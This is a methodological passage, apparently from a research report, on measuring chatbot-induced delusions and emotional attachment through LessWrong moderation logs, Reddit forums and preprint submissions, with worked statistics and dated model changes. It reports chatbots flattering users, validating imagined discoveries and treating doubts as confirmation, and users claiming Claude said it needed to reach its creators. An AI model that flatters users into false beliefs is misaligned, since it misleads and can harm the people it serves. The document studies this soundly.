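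Moderators' stated reasons for rejecting posts are also hard to compare over time, because the list of reasons has changed. The reasons listed at launch included muddled reasoning, beginner-level content about AI and a failure to address earlier discussion, but none concerned text written by a chatbot. By September 2025, moderators could also reject a post because its author seemed to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap" (an LLM, or large language model, is the technology behind chatbots). *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a guide published that month, advises people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot to look at posts with that label. A count of the label would show no cases before moderators introduced it, even if such cases already existed.

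Moderators also choose labels in a hurry. When the log was new, one said that the team gives a post little further thought once it has enough reason to reject it. A search for a single label can miss nearly all relevant cases. During a 2026 argument about the site's AI rules, a critic searched the log for "LLM Writing" and found that moderators had applied the rule by hand about 12 times in six months, while software had applied it far more often. A moderator defending the rules linked to 12 obviously AI-written posts that had been rejected in the previous 12 hours.

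### Ten to twenty a day, or eight

In July 2025, a LessWrong moderator wrote that 10 to 20 new users a day were presenting themselves as case studies in the discovery of an "emergent, recursive process" in a chatbot. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had prompted the chatbot to play a machine that was becoming aware. After looking at a colleague's table, the moderator revised the average to about 8 a day for the previous month, up from below 1 in the past and still rising.

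The moderator gave the 8 without a unit, but it is almost certainly posts per day, because it replaced a daily estimate and left out comments. Another 80 rejected comments were counted over the whole month. Eight posts a day make about 240 a month, and adding the comments brings the total to 320, or nearly 11 a day, just inside the original range. Treating both numbers as daily would give 88, well above the 60 or so new users the moderators faced on a heavy morning. Some users may have posted more than once, in which case the number of people was lower.

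The moderator was still puzzled by the 8. The team usually had about 30 new users to process each morning and seemed to reject more than half of them, probably more than three-quarters, for AI-generated text. That would be 15 to 23 people a day. One possible explanation was that the team often put off the task because it was annoying, so new users piled up. After a skipped day, a moderator would find 60 new users and remember that number, even though the rate was still 30 a day. The moderator may also have lumped together people who thought they had awakened a machine and people who had merely let a chatbot write their essay.

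The same moderator's estimate changed again about eight months later, when they recalled having written "15-20" a day. Using that recollection as the baseline would overstate the subsequent decline.

These discrepancies cast little doubt on the rise itself. If cases arrive independently at an average of 8 a day, chance often moves a single day's count by three or so, but typically moves a month's total of 240 by only about 15. The size of the rise is much less certain, because it depends on a starting figure that the moderator did not state exactly. The count rose about ninefold if "below 1" means 0.9 posts a day, but fortyfold if it means 0.2.

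### Chatbots that recommend the forum

The moderator suspected that chatbots were sending these people to LessWrong. A reader spent 20 minutes checking this by asking several chatbots where to post such material. Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and a free chatbot on deepai.org all suggested LessWrong. The reader held some of the chats in private browser windows, but others while logged in to an account that had mentioned LessWrong before, which may have influenced the answers. A handful of chats in one month shows that chatbots did recommend the forum, but not whether they had started to do so more often.

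Routing makes it very hard to estimate from the queue how common the belief is. One reader of the July estimate reasoned that if LessWrong alone received 10 to 20 such people a day, the general picture had to be alarming. Another replied that this argument assumed LessWrong's share of cases matched its share of internet users, and that the routing test undercut it. If chatbots direct people to LessWrong in particular, the forum may receive submissions from a large fraction of everyone who wants to publish such a thing. A third reader guessed that for every visible case, between 10 and 10,000 people had such conversations but never posted. At 8 cases a day, that would be 80 to 80,000 people a day.

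Routing is a problem for comparisons over time only if it changes. If chatbots had always sent one in ten of these users to LessWrong, the count would still rise and fall with the number of people who had something to post. But routing changes if a new model version lists the forum first rather than fifth, or if more people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine where to publish.

A forum could measure how many of its new users come from chatbots by asking them how they found it. Sloan (2026), in *The new funnel*, quotes Justin Duke of Buttondown, a newsletter service that asks people this when they sign up. Over the first quarter of 2026, "an LLM" went from a surprising answer to an overwhelming one, and Duke attributes almost all of a recent spike in growth to these referrals. If LessWrong asked the same question, it could chart the share of new users who gave that answer each month.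 Researchers could also repeat the reader's test more carefully by asking each model version a fixed set of questions many times, from fresh accounts, and recording how often it named each forum and in what position. They could test past versions only where the company still offers them.

### From awakenings to machine-learning papers

By about March 2026, the same moderator was seeing far fewer posts about awakened chatbots. Instead, people were submitting reports of machine-learning experiments they had worked on with ChatGPT for months, such as disabling part of a model to see how its behaviour changed. The reports sounded plausible at a glance but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting, and their authors often admitted they were not experts. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of these posts was legitimate.

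Another kind of post appeared later in 2026. Twice in one week, new users wrote that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had told them it was important for it to talk to its creators, and they wanted help posting its message. The moderator was fairly sure that the version involved was Opus 4.7, because some of the users named it. These users seemed worried and wanted to do the right thing, whereas those in 2025 had seemed thrilled to be part of something out of science fiction.

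The decline in awakening posts could mean that newer models were less sycophantic and misled fewer people. It could equally mean that the same sort of person was now making a different claim. Someone whose chatbot claimed to have awakened in 2025 might have found, a year later, that the newer version designed experiments instead. Awakening posts would then fall while the number of people with an imaginary discovery stayed the same. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to count both kinds of post throughout the period. The moderator's 2026 remarks are impressions and include no daily figures to compare with the 8 a day from June 2025, but somebody could produce those figures from the log.

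### Rules and advice that change the count

LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI writing on 24 March 2025, according to the writer Gwern. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* attributes the decision to a growing number of posts and comments that looked AI-written. The increase was therefore under way a month before OpenAI's April update. The policy probably also led moderators to reject posts they would previously have accepted. If the months with fewer than one case a day came before the policy, it caused some of the rise in cases.

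Advice to users also affects the record. The moderator who made the July estimate had asked for a post that would talk such people out of their beliefs, and *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* was the response. It urges people who still believe in their idea to go "cold turkey" by writing it up without AI help and sharing it with other humans. It also invites people LessWrong has rejected to stay and perhaps try again. A user who takes this advice may resubmit the same belief in plainer prose, and moderators may accept the new post or label it differently.

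The September guide recommends that before sharing a supposed breakthrough, users show it to a different model, in a fresh account if possible, and ask for a critical analysis without saying whose work it is. Users who accept a discouraging verdict never enter the queue. They have changed their beliefs, but in a count of rejections they look the same as users who decided to post somewhere else.

The rules changed again in March 2026. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the site's team admitted that it had enforced an effective ban on AI prose "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". Software was already rejecting new users' posts if they scored too high for AI text. The team extended this check to established users and lowered the threshold. It also introduced labelled blocks for AI text, which the software does not score.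 Rejections could therefore rise because of the lower threshold, or fall because users moved their AI text into the blocks, even if the same people kept writing the same things.

The software assesses how someone wrote a text, which is a poor guide to what they believe. The AI researcher Neel Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose and then edits the result. He listed four of his posts written with substantial AI help, and all four scored zero. Someone with a grand theory who worked the same way might also pass, and a sensible newcomer who pasted in a chatbot's summary would not.

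### Bans on Reddit and submissions to preprint servers

The "over 100" bans on r/accelerate, the pro-AI Reddit community, are harder to interpret than LessWrong's figures because they are a running total with no starting date. The rate would be nearly two a day if the moderators had been banning such users for two months, but about two a week if they had been doing it for a year. They had issued the bans quietly until the announcement, in which they mentioned an "uptick" that month but gave no monthly figures.

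These moderators also had a theory about the cause, which may have influenced whom they banned. In the announcement, which 404 Media quotes, one of them called chatbots "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" that reinforce unstable personalities. One advantage of the tally is that it counts accounts instead of posts.

Engineering Archive, or engrXiv, is a preprint server where researchers post papers before peer review. Its submissions grew from an average of 60 a month to nearly 200, which its team blames on AI-generated papers. The count includes all submissions, so people with delusions may account for very little of the increase. Many of the papers came from "independent researchers" with no institution, who, the team warns, "may or may not be real people". Papers by invented authors would not be cases of a chatbot distorting the author's beliefs. In the past, such submissions were often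 attempts to inflate somebody's citation record on Google Scholar. The team thinks this is no longer the motive but does not suggest another.

The server's response will affect later figures. Papers that look largely AI-generated now face closer scrutiny, and authors without an institution may have to prove their identity. The team expects to catch some legitimate work by mistake. A fall in published papers could therefore reflect the stricter screening, and a fall in submissions could mean authors had gone elsewhere.

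SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers on AI topics for about three months, starting in November 2025. Cohen (2026), the server's director, explains that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, give the server time to write a policy and encourage "AI-oriented authors" to distribute their work in other ways. If those authors turned to other servers, submissions there rose for a reason unrelated to how chatbots behaved that winter.

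A few hundred additional manuscripts a month would be hard to detect among the many thousands submitted to arXiv, the largest preprint server in physics, mathematics and computer science. The number of manuscripts that moderators turn away each month, by subject and reason, would be more useful. The same is true of journals, where total submissions also depend on the journal's reputation, its fees and how much legitimate research people are doing.

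### Dividing up an eightfold rise

Since the number of cases a forum sees is a product of several factors, so is any rise in that number. Suppose that a forum's count increases eightfold. Over the same period, the number of chatbot users doubles, the share of believers who write up their idea grows by half, and routing doubles the share of those who post on this forum. Moderators recognise the same proportion of cases as before. All these figures are invented. They give

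8 = 2 × 1.5 × 2 × change in belief,

so the share of users who develop the belief has grown by a factor of 8 / 6, or about 1.3. An eightfold rise in the queue would then reflect an increase of one-third in the share of users with the belief.

The change in belief is what remains after dividing by the other figures, so the result is sensitive to them. The table shows three variations, each changing one number.

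| | First example | More routing | More alert moderators | Smaller starting count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cases seen | × 8 | × 8 | × 8 | × 16 |
| Users | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Share who write it up | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Share who post on this forum | × 2 | × 3 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Share the moderators recognise | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.25 | × 1 |
| Change in belief | × 1.3 | × 0.9 | × 1.1 | × 2.7 |

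If routing tripled instead of doubling, the belief became slightly rarer. If the starting count was half as large as the researcher thought, the belief became almost three times as common. Errors in several factors can also compound. If the estimates for users, write-ups and routing could each be off by a factor of 1.25 in either direction, the belief could have become anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6 times as common as it was.

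For LessWrong, only the growth in chatbot users is known even roughly. The moderators' figures are therefore not enough to establish that the belief itself became more common in 2025, although it may well have.

### Turning rejected posts into a usable series

Researchers would do better to reclassify the posts from scratch than to rely on the moderators' labels or recollections. They should collect accepted first submissions as well as rejected ones, because moderators let more cases through in lenient months. Both are public on LessWrong, but researchers would need the moderators' help to obtain removed items from Reddit or a preprint server. Limiting the sample to each person's first submission keeps repeat attempts from inflating the count and excludes the established users to whom LessWrong extended automatic rejection in 2026.

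The next step is to write a coding scheme, a set of questions that coders answer about every post. It is best to ask separately whether the author claims that a chatbot is conscious, whether they claim an important discovery, whether they report that a chatbot endorsed the discovery, whether the text looks AI-written, and whether it is fiction. The scheme should include examples of borderline posts, with instructions for coding them.

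The September guide lists signs that could serve as a starting point. The supposed breakthrough is often in physics, mathematics, AI or consciousness, and the author has no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field. Words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "coherence" are common, but vocabulary alone is a weak criterion because physicists ordinarily use "quantum" and "coherence", and anyone who has read the guide can avoid the listed words.

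A rejection for AI writing also doesn't guarantee that the post makes a grand claim. When a LessWrong user tried the guide's test on three rejected posts, GPT-5 described one of them as "a measured integration plan" rather than a lone user's announcement of a discovery. Coders would need to read that post themselves before deciding whether to count it.

Coders should not know when a post was written. A coder who expects a peak in May 2025 will tend to count doubtful cases from that month. Researchers should shuffle the posts and remove dates, usernames, the moderators' reasons and the names of model versions, since "GPT-4o" or "Opus 4.7" would reveal the period. The style of the text may still reveal it. Researchers can test this by asking coders to guess the year of each post in a sample and checking whether they do better than chance.

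At least two people should code the same posts independently. Suppose that two coders each judge 40 of 200 posts to be about an awakened AI, and that they agree on 30 of these. They also agree that 150 posts are about something else, so they agree on 180 posts, or 90%. But if each had picked 40 posts at random, they would still have agreed on 68% on average: 4% where both said yes (0.2 × 0.2) and 64% where both said no (0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa compares the two:

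κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

The researchers should calculate kappa separately for each period. LessWrong's moderators sometimes disagreed about the machine-learning papers of 2026, so coders may too. If agreement drops in the later months, part of any apparent change in the number of cases may be due to cases becoming harder to classify.

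The researchers also need a dated list of everything that could have changed the queue: new rules, new software thresholds, published guides, changes to the sign-up form and prominent press coverage. Classifying every post by one scheme removes the effect of changes in labelling, but it can't remove the effect of a rule that stopped people from submitting. Software can apply the same scheme to far more posts than people can read, as long as someone checks its classifications against the human coding.

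### Telling flattery from cheap text

Chatbots can add grand theories to a moderation queue without being sycophantic, because they help people quickly write up theories they already held. Comparing posts that make grand claims with other AI-written posts can help separate this effect from sycophancy. If faster writing is the only cause, both kinds of post should increase at about the same rate. Suppose that AI-written first posts rise from 100 to 300 a month, and that those with grand claims rise from 20 to 60. Their share stays at 20%, so there is no sign of another cause. If they rise from 20 to 120 instead, their share doubles to 40%, which an equal boost to all posts can't explain. Sycophancy could be the reason, but so could routing, because a chatbot may recommend LessWrong to a user with a theory of consciousness and a blogging site to a user with an essay on productivity. Faster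 writing may also help grand theories more than other posts, since they tend to be long.

If more people submit grand claims in their own words and mention a chatbot's encouragement, faster writing can't explain the increase. This comparison works best for posts from before July 2025, when instructions to write without AI help were added to the explainer.

Some rejected posts also include or link to the conversation behind them. Coders can check these conversations for three warning signs mentioned in the September guide: the chatbot praised the idea, assured the user that they were not crazy, or treated the user's doubts as proof that the idea was right. This would give direct evidence of that person's exposure. But people choose which conversations to share, and they are more likely to share one in which the chatbot praised their idea.

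## Measuring beliefs and attachment from forum posts

Rejection logs mostly record people who already believe something dramatic. Ordinary forum posts also show milder changes, such as a user naming a chatbot or starting to rely on it for emotional support. To measure these changes, researchers collect posts, decide which features to look for, label each post and calculate the share of each day's posts with each label. An error at any of these steps can be mistaken for a change in users.

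### From posts to a daily share

Datasets of forum posts can be incomplete before analysis begins. For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Reddit's data service gave them only the 1,506 top-ranked posts, and members may be less inclined to upvote posts about regret or harm. Archives of Reddit include unpopular posts, but moderators remove some posts and authors delete others. For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) started with 849,603 posts from 20 forums about AI systems and excluded about 181,000, more than a fifth, that had been removed or deleted.

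Researchers can define features of posts in advance, such as "claims that an AI is conscious", or use software to find recurring ones. Features defined in advance are easier to interpret, but software can detect trends that nobody thought to look for. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a Berkeley study, used software to find features in 137,154 posts by 89,346 users between December 2022 and November 2025. The forum opened one day after ChatGPT did.

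The software first converted each post into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a fixed set of 128 features. "Sparse" means that only a few features are active for any one post, which tends to tie each feature to a recognisable subject, such as login problems or romantic relationships with AI.

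The features come without names, so a language model compared posts that strongly activated each feature with posts that did not, and wrote a short description of the difference. A model then judged whether each post fitted the description, with instructions to answer no when uncertain. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with two simpler methods, most features had a close match, and a therapy feature appeared with both. The topics are therefore not just a product of the autoencoder, although this doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

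The researchers excluded 42 features from their analysis, including some that were too generic or too rare. One rare feature, "advanced physics theories or hypotheses", fitted fewer than 0.1% of posts, or under 140 in three years. Even with good labels, anyone studying grandiose manuscripts would learn little from r/ChatGPT.

The last step is a division:

share on a given day = posts with the label / all posts that day.

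Dividing a topic's posts by all posts prevents a busy day from looking like a surge in every topic, but it also makes each topic's share depend on the others. In the week after GPT-5's release in August 2025, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. A topic with a steady four posts a day would have fallen from 3.2% to 0.6% of all posts. This matters less over longer periods, because the trends in total volume did not match the trends in the topics that changed.

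### The rise in emotional posts

The Berkeley researchers smoothed each daily series with a 30-day average and fitted straight lines whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They then repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and called a change stable if it appeared in at least half. The table shows four of the features they group under emotional engagement.

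| Posts about | January 2023 | Later share | Slope rose at | Resamples with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy or emotional support | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 79 |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (April 2025) | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 63 |
| AI consciousness | 1.5% | 2.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, 30 July 2024 | 53 |
| Poetic language | 1.0% | 6.8% (April 2025) | Advanced Voice Mode, 30 July 2024 | 87 |

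The evidence is weakest for posts about consciousness. Their change in slope appeared in barely half the resamples, and their rise over the whole period was not statistically significant. These posts were already fairly common in January 2023, became slightly rarer and then increased.

Posts about therapy and posts about attachment rose together but seem to come mostly from different people. Only 446 users posted about both, out of more than 2,000 who posted about therapy and more than 2,600 who posted about attachment. AI consciousness came up in 6.2% of the posts about attachment alone, but in only 0.8% of those about therapy alone, which is below the forum's average of 1.8%. Therapy posts would therefore be a poor proxy in research on delusions.

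Three of the four features peaked in April 2025, as did posts about naming ChatGPT. OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic update that month, so the later decline is consistent with sycophancy having encouraged such posts. But consciousness and poetic-language posts had been increasing for about nine months by then, and attachment posts for longer, so the update can't have started the rise. The decline could also have happened because users moved to the forums on AI sentience that were growing that spring, or because moderators became quicker to remove their posts.

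### An alert by October 2024

The Berkeley researchers also tested how soon somebody watching the forum could have noticed the increase. An ordinary statistical test repeated every day will eventually raise a false alarm. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, avoids this by keeping a running bet that a feature has become more than 5% more common than it used to be. If a feature used to appear in 2% of posts, the bet is that it now appears in more than 2.1%.

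The bet starts with a wealth of 1. In a simple version that takes one post at a time,

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (x − m)].

Here x is 1 if the post has the feature and 0 if it does not, and m is 1.05 times the feature's past share. The stake, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier posts. If m is 2% and λ is 0.5, each post about therapy raises the wealth by 49%, and every other post lowers it by 1%. Over 100 posts, a wealth of 1 shrinks to about 0.8 if two are about therapy and almost doubles if four are.

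If the feature has not become more common, the bet makes no profit on average, and its wealth has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10. PuLSE therefore raises an alert at 10. Someone who watches three features would wait for 30 on each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most one in ten.

The researchers replayed the posts in order, starting the test at GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The therapy feature would have triggered an alert on 20 October if monitored alone, on 29 October if monitored as one of three features, and in mid-December as one of 64. The AI consciousness feature would have triggered one between late December 2024 and early February 2025 if monitored alone. An alert for spirituality and metaphysics would have followed in early March. These dates are further evidence that the forum began changing before the April update.

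The October date depends on some hindsight, because the researchers chose which features to monitor after they knew that therapy posts had increased. Features learned from the forum's first 16 weeks never triggered an alert about therapy, probably because they captured the topic poorly. An observer in 2024 would have needed up-to-date features and a reason to watch the one for therapy.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* says the alert came months before any public acknowledgement by OpenAI. But OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which appears in the study's own timeline, already had a passage about users becoming emotionally reliant on the model. The monitoring could have shown that a concern OpenAI had raised in general terms was becoming visible on a public forum.

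### How much the release dates can explain

The Berkeley researchers say they are not making formal causal claims, and their method gives good reason for caution. It allowed slopes to change only at the twelve releases, so every lasting change had to be matched to one of them. GPT-4o was released on 13 May 2024, and the listed dates before and after it were 10 January and 30 July. A change at any time from about mid-March to mid-June would therefore probably have appeared as a change on 13 May.

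OpenAI made several other changes in those months. It opened ChatGPT to people without accounts on 1 April 2024, which may have brought in a different kind of user, and introduced memory on 29 April. A chatbot that remembers its users could encourage attachment whether or not it flatters them. The researchers mention memory as a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the dates.

The sycophantic update of April 2025 was not on the list. The closest listed date was 16 April, when OpenAI released two other models, o3 and o4-mini. Even if the researchers had included the update, a 30-day average would have spread an event of a few days over a month. To test the update's effect, they would need unsmoothed daily data and an interrupted time series analysis, which compares the level and trend before and after a dated event.

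The study also excludes removed posts. If moderators tend to remove incoherent manifestos, the people most affected by chatbots are the most likely to be missing from the data. Excluding these posts can also distort trends over time. Suppose users submit 100 posts about an awakened AI every month, and moderators remove 20 of them in March but 60 in June. The number of posts in the archive would fall from 80 to 40. Researchers could check for this by counting removals each month, even if the text is gone.

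### What people find worth posting

People mostly post about things that seem new, surprising or upsetting, so what they post about changes over time even if their use of chatbots does not. On r/ChatGPT, the share of posts about education or studying fell from 5.1% in January 2023 to 1.2% in November 2025. Yet tutoring still accounted for about one in ten ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Students still used ChatGPT, but getting help with an essay was no longer new enough to post about.

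People may have become more willing to post about emotional use over the same period. A user who confided in ChatGPT in 2023 might have kept quiet out of embarrassment, then posted about it in 2025 after seeing others do so. Press coverage also gives people who have never used chatbots this way a reason to post about it. Among r/ChatGPT posts that used the word "bot" or "chatbot", the share discussing the psychological effects of chatbots rose from 1% in January 2023 to 24% in November 2025.

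The complaints about GPT-5 show that forum posts can differ greatly from how people use chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users wrote 1,332 posts in about a week complaining about the new product, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of these posts, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement. OpenAI's economists had estimated that such engagement made up under 2% of messages.

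The Berkeley researchers consider the gap some evidence of how much emotional use matters to people, or at least how much they feel it matters. Differences in how worth posting about people find a complaint could produce such a gap on their own. Users with an emotional connection to the chatbot could be 2% of all users and still make up 30.5% of complaints if they were about 21 times as likely as other users to post one. That is plausible, since someone who has lost a companion has more reason to complain than someone who gets different spreadsheet formulas from the chatbot.

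The two percentages also measure different things, one a share of complaints and the other a share of messages, and neither shows how many people were involved. The definition of emotional engagement was broader for the complaints, too. Only 164 of the 406 posts had the therapy or attachment label, and the rest included grief over lost chats and criticism of emotional limits on the model. If only those 164 are counted, the share is 12%, and emotional users would need to be only about seven times as likely as other users to complain. A small share of messages can still involve many people. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 2% of that is 50 million messages.

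Forums about harm are even more selective. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction for *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*. A language model assigned each post one of 14 themes, which the researchers grouped into five dimensions. The most common dimension, at about 39%, was difficulty with self-regulation, such as dependence, relapse and attempts to cut down. The reported percentages imply a total of about 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected.

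The 39% is not an estimate of how common dependence is among chatbot users, since people join r/ChatbotAddiction because they believe they have a problem. It also depends on how many posts came from each forum, because r/AIDangers is mostly about the wider risks of AI. Allowing only one theme per post can also hide cases. One person described being addicted to AI for about a year, until the chatbot produced something disturbing. The post was counted as a harmful output, so it was left out of the addiction total. Such forums are more useful for learning how people describe dependence, which could help researchers write better labels for a general forum.

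### Before and after new releases

Rahimzadeh and colleagues examined how posts changed around releases by OpenAI and five competitors. After exclusions, they had 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025. A language model identified which AI system each post mentioned and whether its author was positive, negative or neutral about it. For OpenAI, the researchers compared the 46 days before each release with the 46 days after, using only posts that mentioned a single model.

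| Release | Share of posts | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Emotional or human-like engagement with the chatbot | +8.2 |
| GPT-5 | Negative about the model | +10.3 |
| GPT-5 | Positive about the model | −3.5 |
| GPT-5 | Frustration at removed features | +6.8 |
| GPT-5 | Chatbot as a personal companion | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | Negative about the model | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | Emotional or human-like engagement with the chatbot | −7.8 |

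The rise in emotional engagement after GPT-4o seems to support the Berkeley finding, but many of the posts were about the new voice feature, comparisons with the film *Her*, and a dispute over whether one of the voices imitated the actress Scarlett Johansson. A joke about the film would count as emotional engagement even if the poster felt nothing for ChatGPT. An increase lasting many months, like the one on r/ChatGPT, is harder to attribute to a burst of publicity.

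The fall in companion posts after GPT-5 is surprising, given how many users mourned GPT-4o. The labelling method may partly explain it. Software divided the posts into 365 batches, found themes in each batch separately and merged similar themes. To save computing time, the researchers checked each post only against the themes found in its own batch. If the true share of companion posts stayed at 10%, but the software found this theme in every batch before a release and in only half of them afterwards, the measured share would fall from 10% to 5%. Checking every post against the same list of themes would remove this problem.

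Sentiment is also a poor guide to harm. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models fell by 2.5 points in the 46 days after GPT-4.1's release in mid-April 2025, a period that includes both the release and the withdrawal of the sycophantic update. Other releases may explain the improvement, but a flattering model could also please users while misleading them.

### What a post reveals about belief

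As with role-play transcripts, a post's wording may not show whether its author is sincere. The Berkeley study illustrates its consciousness label with invented posts modelled on real ones. In one, a bored user asks about sentience and reports that the chatbot "seemed to 'discover' self-awareness". The post fits the label but doesn't show whether the user believes the chatbot.

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) note in *Illusions of Intimacy* that people on companion forums often treat shocking or failed chats as entertainment, which encourages users to test a chatbot's limits. They collected tens of thousands of screenshots of such chats from 2022 and 2023. A screenshot is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than a user's summary, but half of the conversations in their collection had five turns or fewer. A user may have told the chatbot to play a conscious machine just before the screenshot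 begins.

Chatbots often wrote the posts. The Berkeley study's poetic-language label mainly picks out long passages of AI prose, so its rise to 6.8% shows that more people were posting what ChatGPT wrote. They may have believed it, admired it or wanted to complain about it. A new model with a more poetic style could cause the same rise. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably identify AI-written posts in their data.

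It helps to ask several narrow questions about each post instead of judging belief directly. Does the author claim that the AI is conscious, report that it said so, or discuss somebody else's claim? Does the post seem to be a joke or fiction? Does the author mention acting on the idea, such as by spending money or leaving a partner? A post that makes the claim sincerely and describes a consequential action is much better evidence of belief than one that only mentions consciousness. Researchers can then report a strict count of posts with this stronger evidence and a broad count of all posts that mention AI consciousness. If only the broad count rises, people may be discussing the idea more without more of them believing it.

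### Checking the labels

Labels from language models need a human check even when two models agree. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had two models label the same posts. Where a post could have several labels, the average overlap was about 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if one model labels a post with loneliness, grief and dependence, and the other with grief, dependence and anger, they share two of four labels, an overlap of 0.5. Some results could therefore change considerably with the choice of model. Two models that agreed perfectly could still make the same mistake, such as taking sarcasm literally.

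Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared their sentiment labels with the majority view of three human annotators on 150 posts. The humans judged 42 posts to be negative. The model caught 40 of these, or 95%, but also called 11 of the other 108 negative, or 10%. If these error rates stay the same over time,

measured change = (share of real cases caught − share of other posts wrongly flagged) × real change.

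The difference is about 0.85, so a measured rise of 10.3 points after GPT-5 would correspond to a real rise of about 12 points. This correction is approximate because the 150 posts were not a simple random sample.

Steady errors therefore tend to make a change look smaller than it is. Errors that change over time are more dangerous because they can create a false trend. Suppose a model wrongly labels 1% of posts as claims of AI consciousness in 2024, and 3% in 2025 because more people are discussing the subject in the news. The measured share would rise by about two points even if there were no new believers. Researchers should check the labels separately for each period, and again whenever the chatbot's writing style changes noticeably.

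A simple random sample is inefficient for rare labels. Even at the April 2025 peak, only about 14 of 500 random posts from r/ChatGPT would have been about AI consciousness. It is better to have human coders read a few hundred posts that the model flagged, to count false alarms, and a larger number that it did not flag, to look for missed cases. The researchers then weight the results by how common flagged and unflagged posts are on the forum. As with rejected posts, the coders should not know the dates or the model's answers.

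Human coders can establish what a post says, but not whether its author believes it. With suitable ethical approval, researchers could ask a sample of users what they believe shortly after they post, and compare their answers with the coders' labels. If most posts labelled sincere turned out to be jokes, researchers would need to revise the measure. Some users would not reply, and the most convinced might be the least willing to.

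### Following the same accounts

The share of forum posts that express a belief is measured on different people from one day to the next. On r/ChatGPT, the average user posted 1.5 times in three years, and around half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. An increase in posts about AI consciousness could therefore mean that existing users changed their minds or that new users arrived with the belief.

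The share of a forum's posters who claim that their chatbot is conscious can double without the belief becoming more common among returning users. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 people who post in one month make this claim (1%), and six months later 40 of 2,000 do (2%). If 1,000 of the later group are returning users and 10 of them make the claim, their share is still 1%. The other 30 people who make it are among the 1,000 newcomers.

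To separate the two, researchers would select accounts that were active before a model change and read their posts from before and after it. They would need each account's public posts across Reddit, since few people post often enough on r/ChatGPT alone. They should also choose accounts without regard to what those accounts posted later. If they pick only accounts that went on to announce an awakened AI, as the survey *The Rise of Parasitic AI* does, every history will show a change towards that belief.

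People who stop posting may have lost interest, recovered, moved elsewhere or been banned, so researchers who exclude their accounts could miss both the best and the worst outcomes. Researchers should report how many accounts stopped posting, and whether those that had mentioned AI consciousness stopped more often than others. They also need to record when a chatbot appears to take over an account's writing, because from then on its posts are no longer reliable evidence of what the owner thinks.

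## Dating the exposure when models change often and without notice

Comparing an account's posts from before and after a model change requires knowing when the change reached that user. OpenAI has published a date for most changes to ChatGPT, but it often released them to some users weeks before others. In spring 2025, several changes also came so close together that a rise in cases could match the timing of more than one.

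### A table of dated changes

Most dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes to ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, later updated) covers the memory feature. News reports add details about who received a change first.

| Date | Change | Who received it | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o released | Free and paying users | ChatGPT had opened to people without accounts on 1 April and gained saved memories on 29 April |
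| Late March 2025 | Image generation | Paying users, then free users from 29 March to 1 April | Sign-ups surged |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o update | Paying users and developers, then free users over several weeks | Image generation launched the same week |
| 10 April 2025 | Memory across all past chats | Plus and Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland | Some free users may still have been waiting for the March update |
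| 24–25 April 2025 | Sycophantic GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users generally | The update also changed when GPT-4o saved memories |
| 27–29 April 2025 | New instructions, then rollback | The same users | News coverage of the flattery began |
| 4 May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* report on chatbot delusions | Anyone who read or heard about it | GPT-4o was back on an earlier version |
| 3 June 2025 | Lighter form of memory across chats | Free users | Free users had received a new backup model on 14 May |
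| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o | Most users gradually, business and university plans later | ChatGPT began choosing between models automatically |
| Days later | GPT-4o returned | Paying users only | Free users stayed on GPT-5 |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT | ChatGPT users, but not developers | GPT-5 was retired the same day |

The table leaves out several smaller updates. The log lists four earlier ones to GPT-4o between August 2024 and January 2025, one of them only for paying users. In the August 2024 entry, OpenAI said it wanted to explain exactly how the model's replies had changed but was still researching how to measure and describe such differences. Someone who used "GPT-4o" throughout its first year therefore used several different models.

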